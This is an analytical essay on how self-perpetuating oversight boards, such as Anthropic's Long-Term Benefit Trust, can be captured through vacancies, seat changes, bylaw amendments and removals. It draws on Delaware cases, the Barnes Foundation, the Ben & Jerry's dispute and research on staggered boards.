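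A board can also narrow without help from managers. Busy trustees tend to suggest people they have worked with, and those people later suggest their own colleagues. The members can end up with the same friends and blind spots without anyone planning a takeover. A mix of professions gives some protection. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described founding trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In 2026, Ben Bernanke, an economist and former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined the trust, and Chris Stubbs, an astrophysicist, followed. These appointments widened the range of expertise, but people from different professions can still come through the same few contacts.

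### Delay and timing

Leaving a seat empty can be as useful to a faction as filling it. When a board with an empty seat is split two to two, one faction may expect an opponent to retire soon. If it blocks every candidate until then, it will have a two-to-one majority and can fill both seats itself. Each refusal may look reasonable, since a board can always say it is still looking for the right person. OpenAI's board had a dispute over its empty seats in 2023.

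A board can delay filling a seat even when no faction expects to win. Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino (2020) show in a formal model that directors can keep a policy they all consider worse than an available alternative, or a chief executive they all consider bad, because accepting a modest improvement now may make it harder to get the option they want later. For the same reason, a seat could stay empty for months even if every director would prefer either of the leading candidates to nobody.

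A vacancy on a company's board can weaken the board that oversees the company. While one of the trust's four seats on Anthropic's board was vacant in October 2026, any split between the directors elected by the trust and those elected by stockholders would have been a tie, which the chief executive had the power to break (see loops). Section 223 would let the three remaining trust-elected directors fill such a seat themselves, unless the company's charter or bylaws provided otherwise.

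*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that the trust may have appointed Jay Kreps to the company board late. The trust gained the right to elect more directors at milestones based on time and money raised, so a late appointment would have delayed its influence. The post relied on the timing of an announcement, which is weak evidence, and a slow search would look the same from outside as a deliberate delay. A published deadline for filling each seat would make the two easier to tell apart.

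The timing of resignations matters just as much. Under section 223(d), directors who resign with effect from a future date can normally vote on their own successors. This nearly removes the weakness of a thin majority. If one of three allies plans to leave, all three can first elect another ally to replace them, so the board never reaches a tie. In the two-faction model, the initial majority is certain to lock in if every departure works this way. If half of the departures are sudden, through illness or immediate resignation, it locks in with probability 0.79 instead of the original 0.70.

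Fixed terms make departures easier to predict. A majority can wait for an opponent's term to end and then choose someone else, instead of relying on a chance vacancy. LTBT trustees serve one-year terms, so if a simple majority decides on renewals, a three-to-two majority could become four to one within a year.

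## Changing the number of seats or the bylaws

A majority that can change the size of its board can add allies without waiting for a vacancy. Suppose a five-seat board is split three to two. The three vote to create two more seats and appoint an ally to each, which gives them a five-to-two majority. In the two-faction model, the initial majority sometimes lost control while it waited for members to leave. Adding seats avoids that risk because it takes only one meeting.

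The two opponents cannot prevent this by staying away from meetings. Under Delaware's default rules, three directors are a quorum on a five-seat board, so the other three can add two seats without them. The quorum then rises to four of seven, but section 223 lets a majority of the directors in office fill new seats, so the same three of five can fill them.

Extra seats can also defeat a supermajority rule, which requires more than a simple majority, such as two thirds of the votes. Suppose one faction leads by a single vote on a board of 2r + 1 seats, then adds k seats and fills them all. Its share of the votes becomes

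(r + 1 + k) / (2r + 1 + k).

This reaches two thirds once k is at least r − 1, and three quarters once k is at least 2r − 1.

| Original seats | Faction's votes at the start | New seats needed for two thirds | New seats needed for three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 15 | 8 | 6 | 13 |

Small boards are the easiest to pack. If a faction holds three of five seats and fills one new seat with an ally, it has four votes out of six, or two thirds. A rule requiring a two-thirds vote to dismiss a trustee is therefore little protection if a simple majority can set the number of seats.

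A majority can also abolish seats. If the first opponent's term ends on the same five-seat board, the three can eliminate that seat and outnumber the remaining opponent three to one. When the second opponent's term ends, they can eliminate that seat too and hold every seat that remains. They don't need to find loyal candidates or risk a new member later voting against them. A smaller board also has a smaller quorum.

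*Coster v. UIP Companies, Inc* (Seitz, 2023) describes a board that shrank itself during a dispute. UIP, a property services company, had five board seats, two of them empty. Its two stockholders, Marion Coster and Steven Schwat, each owned half the shares. At a meeting in May 2018, Coster proposed changes to the board's size and membership, and Schwat blocked them. Later that day, the three directors, including Schwat, cut the board to three seats. This left no empty seat for anyone Coster might nominate. It also let two directors form a quorum, where previously all three had to attend.

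### The power to amend the bylaws

A corporation's charter ranks above its bylaws, but the bylaws usually contain the rules on quorum, board size, terms and vacancies. Anyone who can amend the bylaws can change a rule and then act under the new version. If a bylaw requires four of five votes to fill a seat, but amending the bylaws takes only three, then three directors can delete the requirement and fill the seat. Moving the rule into the charter helps only if the charter is harder to amend, and the board of a nonprofit without members may be able to amend the charter too.

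A board majority can remove an opponent without a dismissal vote by changing the rules on who may serve. It could introduce an age limit, cap the number of terms, or exclude people who have worked for a competitor of the AI company. Each rule has a respectable purpose, but the majority could also write it to exclude a particular member. At the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's, for example, new term limits made long-serving members of the independent board ineligible to stay.

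The outcome of a family dispute in Delaware depended on a bylaw of this kind. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (Walsh, 1991), the state Supreme Court describes the fight over the F.M. Kirby Foundation, a charity founded in 1931 with money from a chain of five-and-dime stores. A small group of members elected the directors and any new members. The directors ran the foundation and could amend its bylaws. By 1973, the founder's grandson Fred Kirby was the only member left, although the charter required at least three. He and three siblings were the directors.

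In April 1984, Fred secretly made his wife and four children members of the foundation. The siblings found out two years later. On June 5, 1986, they outvoted Fred three to one and passed a bylaw that made the directors, and only the directors, members. The bylaw would have expelled Fred's wife and children and admitted the siblings, though it looked like a general rule on eligibility. In August, Fred's family met as members, removed the three siblings from the board and elected themselves.

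The court sided with Fred against the siblings, largely because the charter gave existing members the power to elect new ones. The directors could not take that power by changing the bylaws. Walsh contrasts this with an earlier dispute at another charity, the Independence Foundation, where the directors were free to change the method for choosing members because it was in the bylaws.

A court can also strike down a bylaw that the charter allows. In a 1963 case, the trustees of a Delaware hospital association had adopted a bylaw making themselves members. The court found this unreasonable because the existing members, mostly physicians, expected to vote before anyone outside their profession joined.

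The siblings and Delaware's attorney general also argued that Fred had entrenched his family. Walsh largely agreed about the facts but did not consider entrenchment alone a reason to remove him. Fred had tried to strengthen the family's control and had left the required member positions empty for eleven years, which was "clearly too long". But he had since filled them, and there was no proof that the foundation had lost money or that he had profited. Under his management, its assets had grown from $15 million to $195 million.

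According to Walsh, a clear threat to a foundation's charitable goals would be unlawful, so a court could consider more than money. But that threat would be hard to prove with a board that oversees an AI company, because the board's investments could do well for years even after a packed majority stopped objecting to dangerous products.

### Courts protect voters

Shareholders have stronger protection when directors change a board to stay in control. The best-known rule comes from Allen (1988), in *Blasius Industries, Inc. v. Atlas Corporation*. Blasius owned 9.1% of Atlas, a mining company with seven directors. On December 30, 1987, it began asking other shareholders to enlarge the board to fifteen, the most the charter allowed, and elect eight new directors of its choice. The next day, Atlas's directors met by telephone, created two seats and filled them, so Blasius could win at most six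 of the fifteen. They did not wait for their regular meeting a week later because the company's lawyer feared that a court might forbid the change before then.

Allen concluded that the directors had acted in good faith. They thought Blasius's plan for Atlas to borrow heavily and pay cash to shareholders would badly damage the company, and Allen doubted the plan too. He cancelled the two appointments anyway. Under what became known as the Blasius test, directors who act mainly to stop shareholders from electing a new majority need a "compelling justification", and believing that they know better than the shareholders is not one. Blasius still failed to win control, falling about 45,000 shares short of the nearly 1.5 million it needed.

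Delaware's courts later applied the test to Liquid Audio, whose board grew from five seats to seven, as in the example above. The directors added the seats when a challenger looked likely to win places at the annual meeting, and the state Supreme Court struck down the change. In *Pell v. Kill*, a board cut the number of seats up for election from three to one before an expected contest, and the Court of Chancery blocked the plan.

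Once judges demanded a compelling justification, the board almost always lost, so in *Coster* Seitz restated the test in two steps. The board must first show that it faced a real threat to an important corporate interest and that its motives were proper and not selfish. It must then show that its response was reasonable for that threat and neither took away the shareholders' vote nor pressured them to vote a particular way.

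Coster, who owned half of UIP, had asked a court to appoint a custodian with broad powers over the company, which could have allowed business partners to end important contracts. The board responded by selling a one-third stake to Peter Bonnell, a director and senior executive to whom it had long promised shares. The sale ended the deadlock and cut Coster's stake to a third. The court accepted it, partly because Coster could still win a vote by joining with either of the other owners.

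Seitz also says that the Atlas case would have been different if the directors had added seats "on a clear day", before any contest began. A faction that enlarges its board well before a dispute therefore has less to fear from the courts, even when shareholders can sue.

Self-perpetuating boards mostly fall outside this protection. *Delaware Court Enjoins “Board Reduction Plan” Aimed at Undermining Threatened Proxy Contest* (2016), a law review note on *Pell*, quotes the principle behind these cases: "Stockholders elect directors, not the other way around." But the members of a self-perpetuating board choose new directors themselves. Allen reasoned that directors, as the shareholders' agents, cannot decide for themselves whether the shareholders may replace them. When three members of a nonprofit board add two seats, they do not interfere with an election held by anyone else. The Kirby siblings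 tried to rely on takeover cases, including *Unocal*, the main source of the two-step test in *Coster*. Walsh answered that the struggle over the foundation was "in no way comparable" to a takeover.

Members who lose a vote can still go to court and argue that the change broke the charter or bylaws, as the Kirby siblings' opponents successfully did. Walsh also confirmed that directors who lose their seats can ask for a review, but the court will consider only harm to the foundation and its beneficiaries or personal gain by the people in control. The attorney general can sue on the public's behalf.

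A director who stays on the board may have less power to sue on the organisation's behalf. A director of Troy Corporation who owned no stock sued fellow directors on the company's behalf. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in an opinion by Justice Ridgely. Outsiders usually have no standing to sue. In *Wiegand v. the Barnes Foundation* (1953), a Pennsylvania court said that a newspaper's editorial writer could not sue a charity in which he had no legal interest.

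### The Barnes Foundation and the case for flexible size

The Barnes Foundation, which owns a famous collection of modern art, eventually tripled the size of its board. Its founder, Albert Barnes, had left strict instructions about who could run the foundation and where the paintings must stay. In 1951, according to the Barnes Foundation's *The Barnes and Lincoln University*, he gave Lincoln University, a historically Black university, a role in nominating trustees. The board then had five seats, and Lincoln came to nominate trustees for four of them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lincoln U to control 1 Billion Barnes art collection* reported that the death of one long-serving trustee had ended the old majority. An observer predicted that long-standing policies might change too.

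By 2002 the foundation was short of money. According to Goldman's *Just What the Doctor Ordered*, several large charities offered more than $150 million if it moved its gallery from the suburbs to Philadelphia and expanded its board to fifteen. The trustees asked the Montgomery County Orphans' Court for permission that September, and Lincoln opposed the request. Lincoln had the right to nominate most of the board, but this had not given it control of the trustees' decisions.

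The first proposal would have left Lincoln with four nominees out of fifteen, according to The EDU Ledger's *Lincoln University May Fight for Control of Valuable Art, Judge Says*. That would have cut its share from 80% to 27% without removing a trustee. Lincoln settled in 2003 and ended up with five nominees, or one third, so the other ten trustees could win even a two-thirds vote without support from any of them.

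Politicians helped bring about that settlement. The EDU Ledger's *Lincoln University, Barnes Foundation Settle Differences* reports that Pennsylvania's governor promised to help Lincoln with a $100 million fundraising campaign. The attorney general, who publicly supported the foundation's request, met privately with Lincoln's trustees before they voted. A later EDU Ledger article, *Quid Pro Quo Deal Allows Lincoln to Renovate Its Image*, links the deal to millions in public money for Lincoln's campus. An outside group that wants to weaken an appointing body may find it easier to buy that body's consent than to defeat it in court.

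The same dilution could affect the company board that an overseeing board appoints. If Anthropic's board grew from seven seats to nine and stockholders filled both new seats, the four directors elected by the LTBT would become a minority. The trust's power therefore depends on rules that protect both the number of directors it elects and their share of the board.

Judge Stanley Ott approved the larger Barnes board on January 29, 2004, and the move to Philadelphia that December. According to Goldman's summary, Ott allowed the expansion because the number of trustees was an administrative matter, Barnes could not have foreseen the foundation's difficulties, and keeping the old limit would substantially impair its charitable purpose. These are good reasons for letting a board change size, since a founder can't know how many people an organisation will need fifty years later, and a rule nobody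 can change may eventually defeat the purpose it was meant to protect.

New seats can also rescue a failing board. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Donors Held Hostage* describes repeated accusations among the Barnes trustees and mounting legal bills. Adding members can end such a quarrel without forcing anyone out. New members can also bring missing expertise. Even in *Blasius*, Allen thought the two new directors, experts in mining economics and finance respectively, had strengthened Atlas's board and would have been sensible choices at another time. An overseeing board with no vacancies might need to add a seat for someone who understands a newly discovered risk.

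However, a board may need more members less urgently than it claims. A critic complained in ArtsJournal (2008) that the Barnes trustees did not enlarge the board immediately after Ott allowed it, although new members could have helped raise money. The critic suspected that the trustees wanted to move to Philadelphia rather than make the old site work.

Ott also complained that the attorney general had supported the trustees' case instead of questioning it, which left the judge to examine their finances alone. But the trustees still had to convince someone outside the board. The sixteen months before the ruling gave Lincoln time to bargain for a fifth nominee. A board free to set its own size would have had little reason to make that concession.

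## Removing members, from inside and from outside

A majority that can dismiss its opponents does not need to wait for a vacancy or add seats. Suppose a five-seat board is split three to two and a simple majority can dismiss any member without giving a reason. The three can dismiss both opponents at one meeting and, as the only directors left, choose two allies to replace them the same afternoon. This makes their control certain, whereas the two-faction model gave them a 70% chance.

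The power to remove members matters even when nobody uses it, because members have a reason not to annoy any three colleagues who could dismiss them. If the other members are split into two pairs, an independent member is safe at first, since neither pair has three votes. But if the independent helps one pair gain an ally, those three can then dismiss the independent.

### Who can remove a member

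In an ordinary Delaware company, directors cannot dismiss one another. Section 141(k) of the Delaware Code gives that power to the stockholders, who can normally remove a director by majority vote, with or without cause. If the board is staggered, they need cause, such as misconduct, unless the charter provides otherwise. Abolishing an occupied seat does not avoid the rule. In *Crown EMAK Partners v. Kurz* (2010), Delaware's Supreme Court rejected a bylaw that would have cut a board below the number of directors then in office.

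A self-perpetuating nonprofit may lack this protection. When section 141 applies to a nonstock corporation, "stockholders" means the corporation's members. If the charter and bylaws do not identify any members, section 102 treats whoever can vote for directors as the members, and on a self-perpetuating board those people are the directors. Together, these sections appear to let a majority of the directors remove a colleague without cause, unless the charter prevents it.

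Under section 5222 of California's Corporations Code, if a nonprofit has no members, a majority of the directors in office can remove any director without cause. Section 5221 also lets the board declare a seat vacant when a director no longer meets a required qualification, but only if that qualification already applied when the director's current term began. A majority therefore cannot invent a qualification and immediately use it to remove a sitting opponent. This limit is sensible but offers little protection, because the same majority can remove the opponent without cause.

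Courts can remove members too, but they need evidence and time. Delaware's Court of Chancery can remove a director after a felony conviction connected with the director's duties, or after a judgment that the director was disloyal. In either case, it must also find that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to avoid irreparable harm. In California, a fellow director or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a nonprofit director for dishonesty or gross abuse of authority. A trustee of a Delaware trust can ask the Court of Chancery to remove another trustee, for example for a breach of trust.

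Whoever appoints a board member can often remove them too, as with the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company. A self-perpetuating board appoints its own members, so an outsider can remove them only if the law or the founding documents allow it.

### Short terms

Colleagues can also remove a member by declining to renew their term. They don't need grounds or a hearing, and the member has little to challenge in court because the term has ended. If members serve one-year terms and their colleagues decide on renewals, each member can lose their seat this way every year.

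How much this helps a thin majority depends on whether members vote on their own renewal and on what happens after a tie. Suppose again that a board is split three to two, and that the five terms end at different times of the year in a random order. If everyone votes, the three renew one another and refuse to renew either opponent, so their side holds all five seats within a year.

If members cannot vote on their own renewal, a bloc of three on a five-member board can still remove both opponents. When an opponent's term ends, the other four members vote three to one against renewal. When a bloc member's term ends, the other four split two to two. The bloc member stays if a tie keeps members in office, as it would under Delaware's rule that directors serve until a successor is elected.

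If a tie empties the seat, the order matters. With probability 2/5 an opponent's term ends first, and the majority fills that seat with an ally. With probability 3/5 one of the majority's own terms ends first, which leaves two members on each side and an empty seat. The next term to end is then equally likely to come from either side, and the other side will be able to fill both seats. The initial majority wins with probability

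2/5 + (3/5)(1/2) = 7/10.

This is the same probability as in the earlier model, but one side now gains lasting control after two expired terms at most.

| Rule on a board split three to two | Can the three remove the other two? | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, no reason required | Yes | One meeting |
| One-year terms, everyone votes on renewals | Yes | Up to a year |
| One-year terms, no vote on one's own renewal, a tie keeps the member | Yes | Up to a year |
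| One-year terms, no vote on one's own renewal, a tie empties the seat | With probability 0.7; otherwise the two gain control | Up to a year |
| Four of five votes required | No, unless they can first add seats | None |
| Removal by a court for cause | Only with evidence | Often months or years |

Long terms reduce this pressure but also keep a poor member in place longer. A one-year term can be harmless if someone outside the board decides on renewals, or if renewal is automatic unless nearly all the other members object.

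### Ben & Jerry's

When Unilever, the consumer goods company, bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a self-perpetuating board that it could not dismiss. The terms are public because Ben & Jerry's co-founder Ben Cohen filed the merger agreement in court with his declaration (Cohen, 2022, *Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits*). The agreement gave seven of the board's eleven seats to independent directors, known as Class I. The other four went to the chief executive, one director chosen by Unilever's subsidiary Conopco, and two chosen by another company, Meadowbrook Lane.

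Directors served one-year terms, but each class of directors chose its own candidates, and Conopco had to elect them. Conopco could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to in writing. The one-year terms therefore did not threaten the independent directors as a group, because Conopco could not refuse to renew them.

The board was primarily responsible for the company's social mission and brand integrity. It could block products and marketing that it reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand. Unilever controlled finance and operations, and could appoint or dismiss the chief executive after consulting a committee of the board. Directors also had to follow Unilever's code of business conduct, a requirement that became important 25 years later.

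Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), from the independent directors' side of the current lawsuit, quotes Unilever's former chief counsel. The lawyer described the board as permanent and added, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

In 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board decided to end sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank, which meant not renewing the licence of the company's Israeli partner, Avi Zinger. Unilever objected. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes the boycotts that followed, the state pension funds that sold their holdings, and an 8% fall in Unilever's share price within a week. In 2022 Unilever gave Zinger permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. That July, Fortune (2022) reported that Ben & Jerry's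 had sued to stop the deal, arguing that it broke the merger agreement.

The two sides settled in December 2022. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to make several payments, including $2 million a year to support Palestinian almond farmers. Zinger kept the rights. The board kept all its seats, but Unilever had overridden the decision the board cared about most by selling what it was trying to control.

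The directors sued again in November 2024. They accused Unilever of blocking statements about the war in Gaza and, in a later version of the complaint, criticism of President Trump. Unilever denied censoring the company. In March 2025 Unilever told the board it intended to replace the chief executive, David Stever, who had worked at the company for more than thirty years. The directors said that a Unilever executive had told Stever to "fix your board" and that Unilever, after considering the plan for months, gave them four days to respond. Unilever said Stever resigned voluntarily.

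Even by the directors' own account, the merger agreement required Unilever only to consult them in good faith before replacing Stever. Their protection against removal did not cover him, though he carried out their decisions as chief executive. An oversight board that cannot choose the chief executive can lose much of its influence even if it keeps all its members.

Ben & Jerry's co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned in protest in September 2025. In Michigan Public's *Ben & Jerry's co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigns over dispute with owner Unilever* (2025), the law professor Ann Lipton traces the tension to the merger agreement, which divided messaging from operations without making the boundary clear.

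Unilever separated its ice cream business in December 2025, and the new Magnum Ice Cream Company became Ben & Jerry's parent. Within days, Ben & Jerry's (2025) announced a nine-year limit on board service, which counted years already served, and asked every director to recommit to Magnum's code of business integrity. The company told the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors, Jennifer Henderson and Daryn Dodson, that they were ineligible. CFO Brew's *Magnum Ice Cream trims Ben & Jerry's board* (2026) reports that the last independent directors left on January 1, 2026, after they declined to certify the code. That left two of the eight directors, whom Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) describes as linked to Magnum and Unilever.

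Magnum says it removed nobody. *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (ConfectioneryNews, 2026) reports the company's position that some directors had served too long and others, including Mittal, were ineligible because of misconduct or policy breaches. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that three independent directors had made themselves ineligible by refusing to sign the code. Magnum says the nine-year limit applies to board members throughout the business and reflects normal good governance.

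The directors call this "removal in substance". They point out that nobody made the written request that the agreement requires, and that most of the independent directors who lost their seats had served for less than nine years. They allege that the new code would have given Magnum control over their personal phones and social media. They claim that when they chose Chris Miller, a former employee, for a seat, Magnum's chief executive first welcomed the appointment, and the company then blocked it by backdating its new bylaws. They also accuse Magnum of changing the quorum rules so that the board could meet without any independent directors.

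The directors' argument looks stronger on the term limit than on the code of conduct. The 2000 agreement let independent directors renew one another every year, and a nine-year limit takes away part of that choice. According to ConfectioneryNews, the agreement barred people from serving if they had failed to tender shares in the original offer, publicly disparaged the parent company, breached the agreement or tried to sabotage the acquisition, but not because they had served for a long time. The directors did have to follow the parent's code of conduct, but it is less clear whether they also had to accept any new demand the parent later added to it.

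On August 21, 2026, the federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the Ben & Jerry's lawsuit against Unilever, and part of an eighth. Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports his ruling that the independent directors and the company's charitable foundation had no right to sue on Ben & Jerry's behalf. In a passage quoted in DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026), Castel acknowledged a tension between the authority the agreement gives the board and the limits it places on the directors' power to sue. Food Online (2000) had reported that two board members could sue Unilever at Unilever's expense, a right that protects the board only if those members are willing to sue.

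The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and, on their own behalf, the missed settlement payments. Castel has not decided whether those claims are correct, as Magnum stressed in its statement to Mishra (2026, *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit*).

Days after the ruling, the company named three new independent directors: a civil rights lawyer, the head of a progressive think tank and an environmental campaigner. ESG Post's *Ben & Jerry's appoints three independent directors to strengthen social mission governance* reports that the company had searched for them with a recruitment agency. Cohen told VTDigger's Theo Wells-Spackman that they seemed like "really, really good people" but that the company had added them illegally. The company responded that it had followed the merger agreement.

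Under the agreement, a majority of the independent directors in office chooses new ones, so if none are in office, nobody can make the choice. If every independent director had left in the short period before the merger took effect, the other directors were to choose three people with no ties to either company. The rules for the permanent board contain no such provision. An owner that empties a self-perpetuating board can therefore argue that someone has to refill it, and that only the owner is left to do so.

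By the test for capture, Magnum clearly gained power through eligibility rules. It is less clear that the board has abandoned its mission. The new directors' careers suggest sympathy with the mission, but whether they publish statements that Magnum dislikes will be a better sign. A court could still undo the change. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, whose paper Gioino summarises, warn more broadly that such boards may harm both investors and their own cause.

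### When an outsider removes most of a board

Two disputes in Washington in 2025 show what a board's remaining members can do after a sudden purge, although neither board was self-perpetuating. The president appoints the members of both with the Senate's approval.

Congress created the US Institute of Peace in 1984 to help prevent and resolve conflicts abroad. Three of its fifteen board seats belong to the secretary of state, the secretary of defense and the president of the National Defense University. Congress allowed the US president to remove the other members only on grounds such as a felony conviction or persistent neglect of duty, or when eight board members or certain congressional committees recommended it.

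In March 2025 President Trump dismissed all the members of the United States Institute of Peace's board except the three who served because of their government posts. Those three then acted for the whole board and replaced the institute's acting president, George Moose. The new leadership dismissed nearly all the staff and transferred the headquarters building to another part of the government.

If the dismissals were valid, the three remaining members were the entire board; otherwise, they were a small minority acting without their colleagues. On May 19, 2025, the federal judge Beryl Howell ruled that the dismissals were unlawful and cancelled what they and their appointees had done. Moose returned to the building. On June 27, an appeals court suspended the ruling while the government appealed, because it thought the institute probably exercised enough executive power for the president to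 dismiss its board at will. The administration took control again, and in December it put Trump's name on the building.

Moose's side won in court and then held the institute for about five weeks. The ruling came two months after the purge, and by then most of the staff had lost their jobs. In two months, the remnant of a board overseeing an AI company could elect a new company board, and that board could release a model. A rule that a remnant may do nothing but fill vacancies until the full quorum returns would limit the damage, provided someone outside the remnant could enforce it.

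The Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which distributed federal money to American public radio and television stations, resisted for longer. In April 2025 the White House emailed three of its five directors to dismiss them. The corporation went to court, arguing that Congress had made it a private nonprofit and not a government agency. It also changed its bylaws so that nobody, including the president, could remove a director without the other directors' agreement.

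In June, federal judge Randolph Moss refused to issue an injunction protecting the three, but they continued to serve. In July the Justice Department sued to remove them, and Congress cancelled $1.1 billion of the corporation's funding. The corporation began closing down in August, and its board voted in January 2026 to dissolve it.

The new bylaw may have helped the directors keep their seats, but it could not protect the funding. Similarly, Magnum stopped funding Ben & Jerry's charitable foundation when its trustees did not agree to governance changes, including term limits for trustees. The foundation announced in July 2026 that it would close by the end of the year. An outsider who cannot remove a board may be able to cut off its funding, so an overseeing board's independence also depends on who pays for its staff, its lawyers and its access to information.

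The broadcasting corporation's bylaw let sitting directors veto removals by the person who appointed them. The same rule would be more dangerous on a self-perpetuating board, where members also choose their own successors, because no outsider would have any control over who serves.

### Members whom nobody can remove

Strong protection against removal can also keep members on the board who are absent or have conflicts of interest. A member who never attends can deprive a small board of its quorum or make a supermajority harder to reach. A member with a financial interest in a rival AI company could vote on whether to delay a product. A member could also keep voting on who runs the company the board oversees while negotiating for a job there.

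Magnum describes Mittal as a member of this kind. In counterclaims filed on September 4, 2026, the company accused the former chair of fostering a toxic culture, appointing friends instead of independent candidates, and directing about $350,000 from the Ben & Jerry's Foundation to a nonprofit Mittal had founded. Mittal's lawyer replied, in Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026), that Magnum was using intimidation and repeating allegations that Unilever executives had once denounced as slander. Mittal is also suing for defamation.

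No court has decided who is right. If the accusations are true, the removal clause protected someone who should have been removed, since only a majority of the independent directors could request Mittal's removal, and Mittal's friends among them would have been unlikely to do so. If they are false, the case shows how a parent company can use allegations of misconduct to get rid of a critic. A rule allowing removal for cause would not solve this problem by itself, because its effect depends on who judges the accusation, and neither the owner nor the member's allies are suitable judges.

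A faction can easily stretch a ground for removal such as "conduct harmful to the mission" to cover a colleague who disagrees with it. Removal for missing a set number of meetings is harder to abuse, because anyone can count absences. California lets a nonprofit's bylaws provide for this, as long as the rule existed when the director was elected.

A board can also limit a conflicted member's role without removing them. Delaware's Court of Chancery accepted this in a dispute over the dismissal of Arthur T. Demoulas, chief executive of the Market Basket supermarket chain. Mondaq reports that the independent directors had formed an executive committee that excluded one of Demoulas's allies on the board. The court found that they had a rational reason, because they believed the ally would harm the company by passing on information. The exclusion lasted five months, and the court noted that a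 much longer one might be unfair.

This is a milder remedy than dismissal, but a faction could use it against an honest dissenter. Three trustees might say that a fourth cannot keep secrets, then move important discussions to a committee without that person. The excluded trustee would keep the title and vote, but the company could train and release a new model in five months, before the trustee learned why anyone had been worried about it.

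## What research on entrenched boards has found

Economists have spent decades testing whether company directors who are hard to remove do a worse job. Nearly all the evidence comes from ordinary companies, whose shareholders can eventually vote directors out. Much of it relies on Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the book value of its assets.

Tobin's Q is an awkward measure for an overseeing board. If trustees stopped the release of a profitable but dangerous AI model, the company's Q might fall, and their success would appear as a failure in a study based on Q. A rule that entrenches directors could therefore lower a company's value and still protect its mission. Research on how directors treat the chief executive is more relevant, because an overseeing board may also have to judge managers who influenced its membership.

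### Protection from removal

The best-studied protection is the staggered board. When a third of the directors face election each year, a challenger must win two annual elections to gain a majority. In *The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (2005), Bebchuk and Cohen found that American public companies with staggered boards had a lower Tobin's Q (market value relative to the book value of assets) than those without. Their data covered the S&P 500 and other significant companies from 1995 to 2002, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the paper (2005). The gap was several times larger than for about two dozen other rules that favour managers.

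Companies might adopt staggered boards to protect themselves because their value is already low. To check this, Bebchuk and Cohen looked at companies that already had a staggered board in 1990 and found that they had lower values between 1995 and 2002, even after adjusting for their value in 1990. This makes that explanation less likely, but some other weakness could still have both encouraged companies to adopt staggered boards and lowered their value later.

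The link between staggered boards and lower company value also depended on whether shareholders could change the rule. About a tenth of staggered boards were set up in bylaws, which shareholders can amend, and these showed no link with lower value. The rest were set up in charters, which shareholders cannot amend on their own. Both kinds give a board continuity, so the lower value seems to come from shutting out determined shareholders.

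Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2009), in *What Matters in Corporate Governance?*, widened the search to 24 provisions and built an "entrenchment index" from six of them:

- staggered boards
- limits on shareholders' power to amend the bylaws
- supermajority requirements for mergers
- supermajority requirements for charter amendments
- poison pills, which stop a hostile bidder from buying enough shares to take control
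- golden parachutes, which are large payments to executives who lose their jobs after a takeover.

Between 1990 and 2003, companies with more of these provisions had lower values and worse stock returns. The Entrenchment Index became a standard tool, and Harvard Law School's *More than 300 research papers have applied the Entrenchment Index* (2015) lists the studies that had used it by May 2015. Other scholars objected in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Matters in Governance?* (2017) that such indices had encouraged people to equate good governance with stronger shareholder rights, and presented new evidence against the earlier results.

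Cremers, Litov and Sepe (2017), in *Staggered boards and long-term firm value, revisited*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 3,076 companies from 1978 to 2015 and examined what happened when a company adopted or dropped a staggered board. They found no sign that adopting one lowered value, and value rose among adopters that innovated heavily or depended on close relationships with employees, customers and other stakeholders. Their explanation is that a staggered board makes a company's long-term promises more believable, because a new owner cannot quickly break them.

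In *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016), the same researchers report that they looked for a larger benefit from staggered boards where impatient investors press managers for quick profits, and did not find one.

### Companies choose their own rules

Amihud, Schmid and Davidoff Solomon, in *Settling the Staggered Board Debate* (2018), argue that both sides of the debate over whether staggered boards raise or lower a company's value mistook the effects of other differences between companies for the effect of the staggered board. They repeated each side's analysis, with changes, using data on up to 2,961 companies. The table gives their estimates of how much more or less a company was worth with a staggered board.

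| Comparison | Estimated difference in value | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Between companies, with Bebchuk and Cohen's main variables | −2.3% | Yes |
| Between companies, with more company characteristics | −1.5% | No |
| The same, plus the other five provisions in the entrenchment index | About 0% | No |
| Within the same company over time, 1991–2013 | +3.1% | Yes |
| Within the same company over time, 1991–2002 | −2.1% | No |
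| Within the same company over time, 2003–2013 | +1.9% | No |

Even the first estimate is far smaller than the roughly 17% that Amihud and colleagues attribute to Bebchuk and Cohen's original study. The negative effect shrinks as the comparison accounts for more company characteristics because companies do not adopt staggered boards at random. Companies with fast sales growth, high profit margins and rising share prices are less likely to have one. Managers whose share price has fallen may fear that a bidder will buy the company cheaply and adopt a staggered board to protect themselves. If so, a simple comparison makes the staggered board appear to cause problems that came before it.

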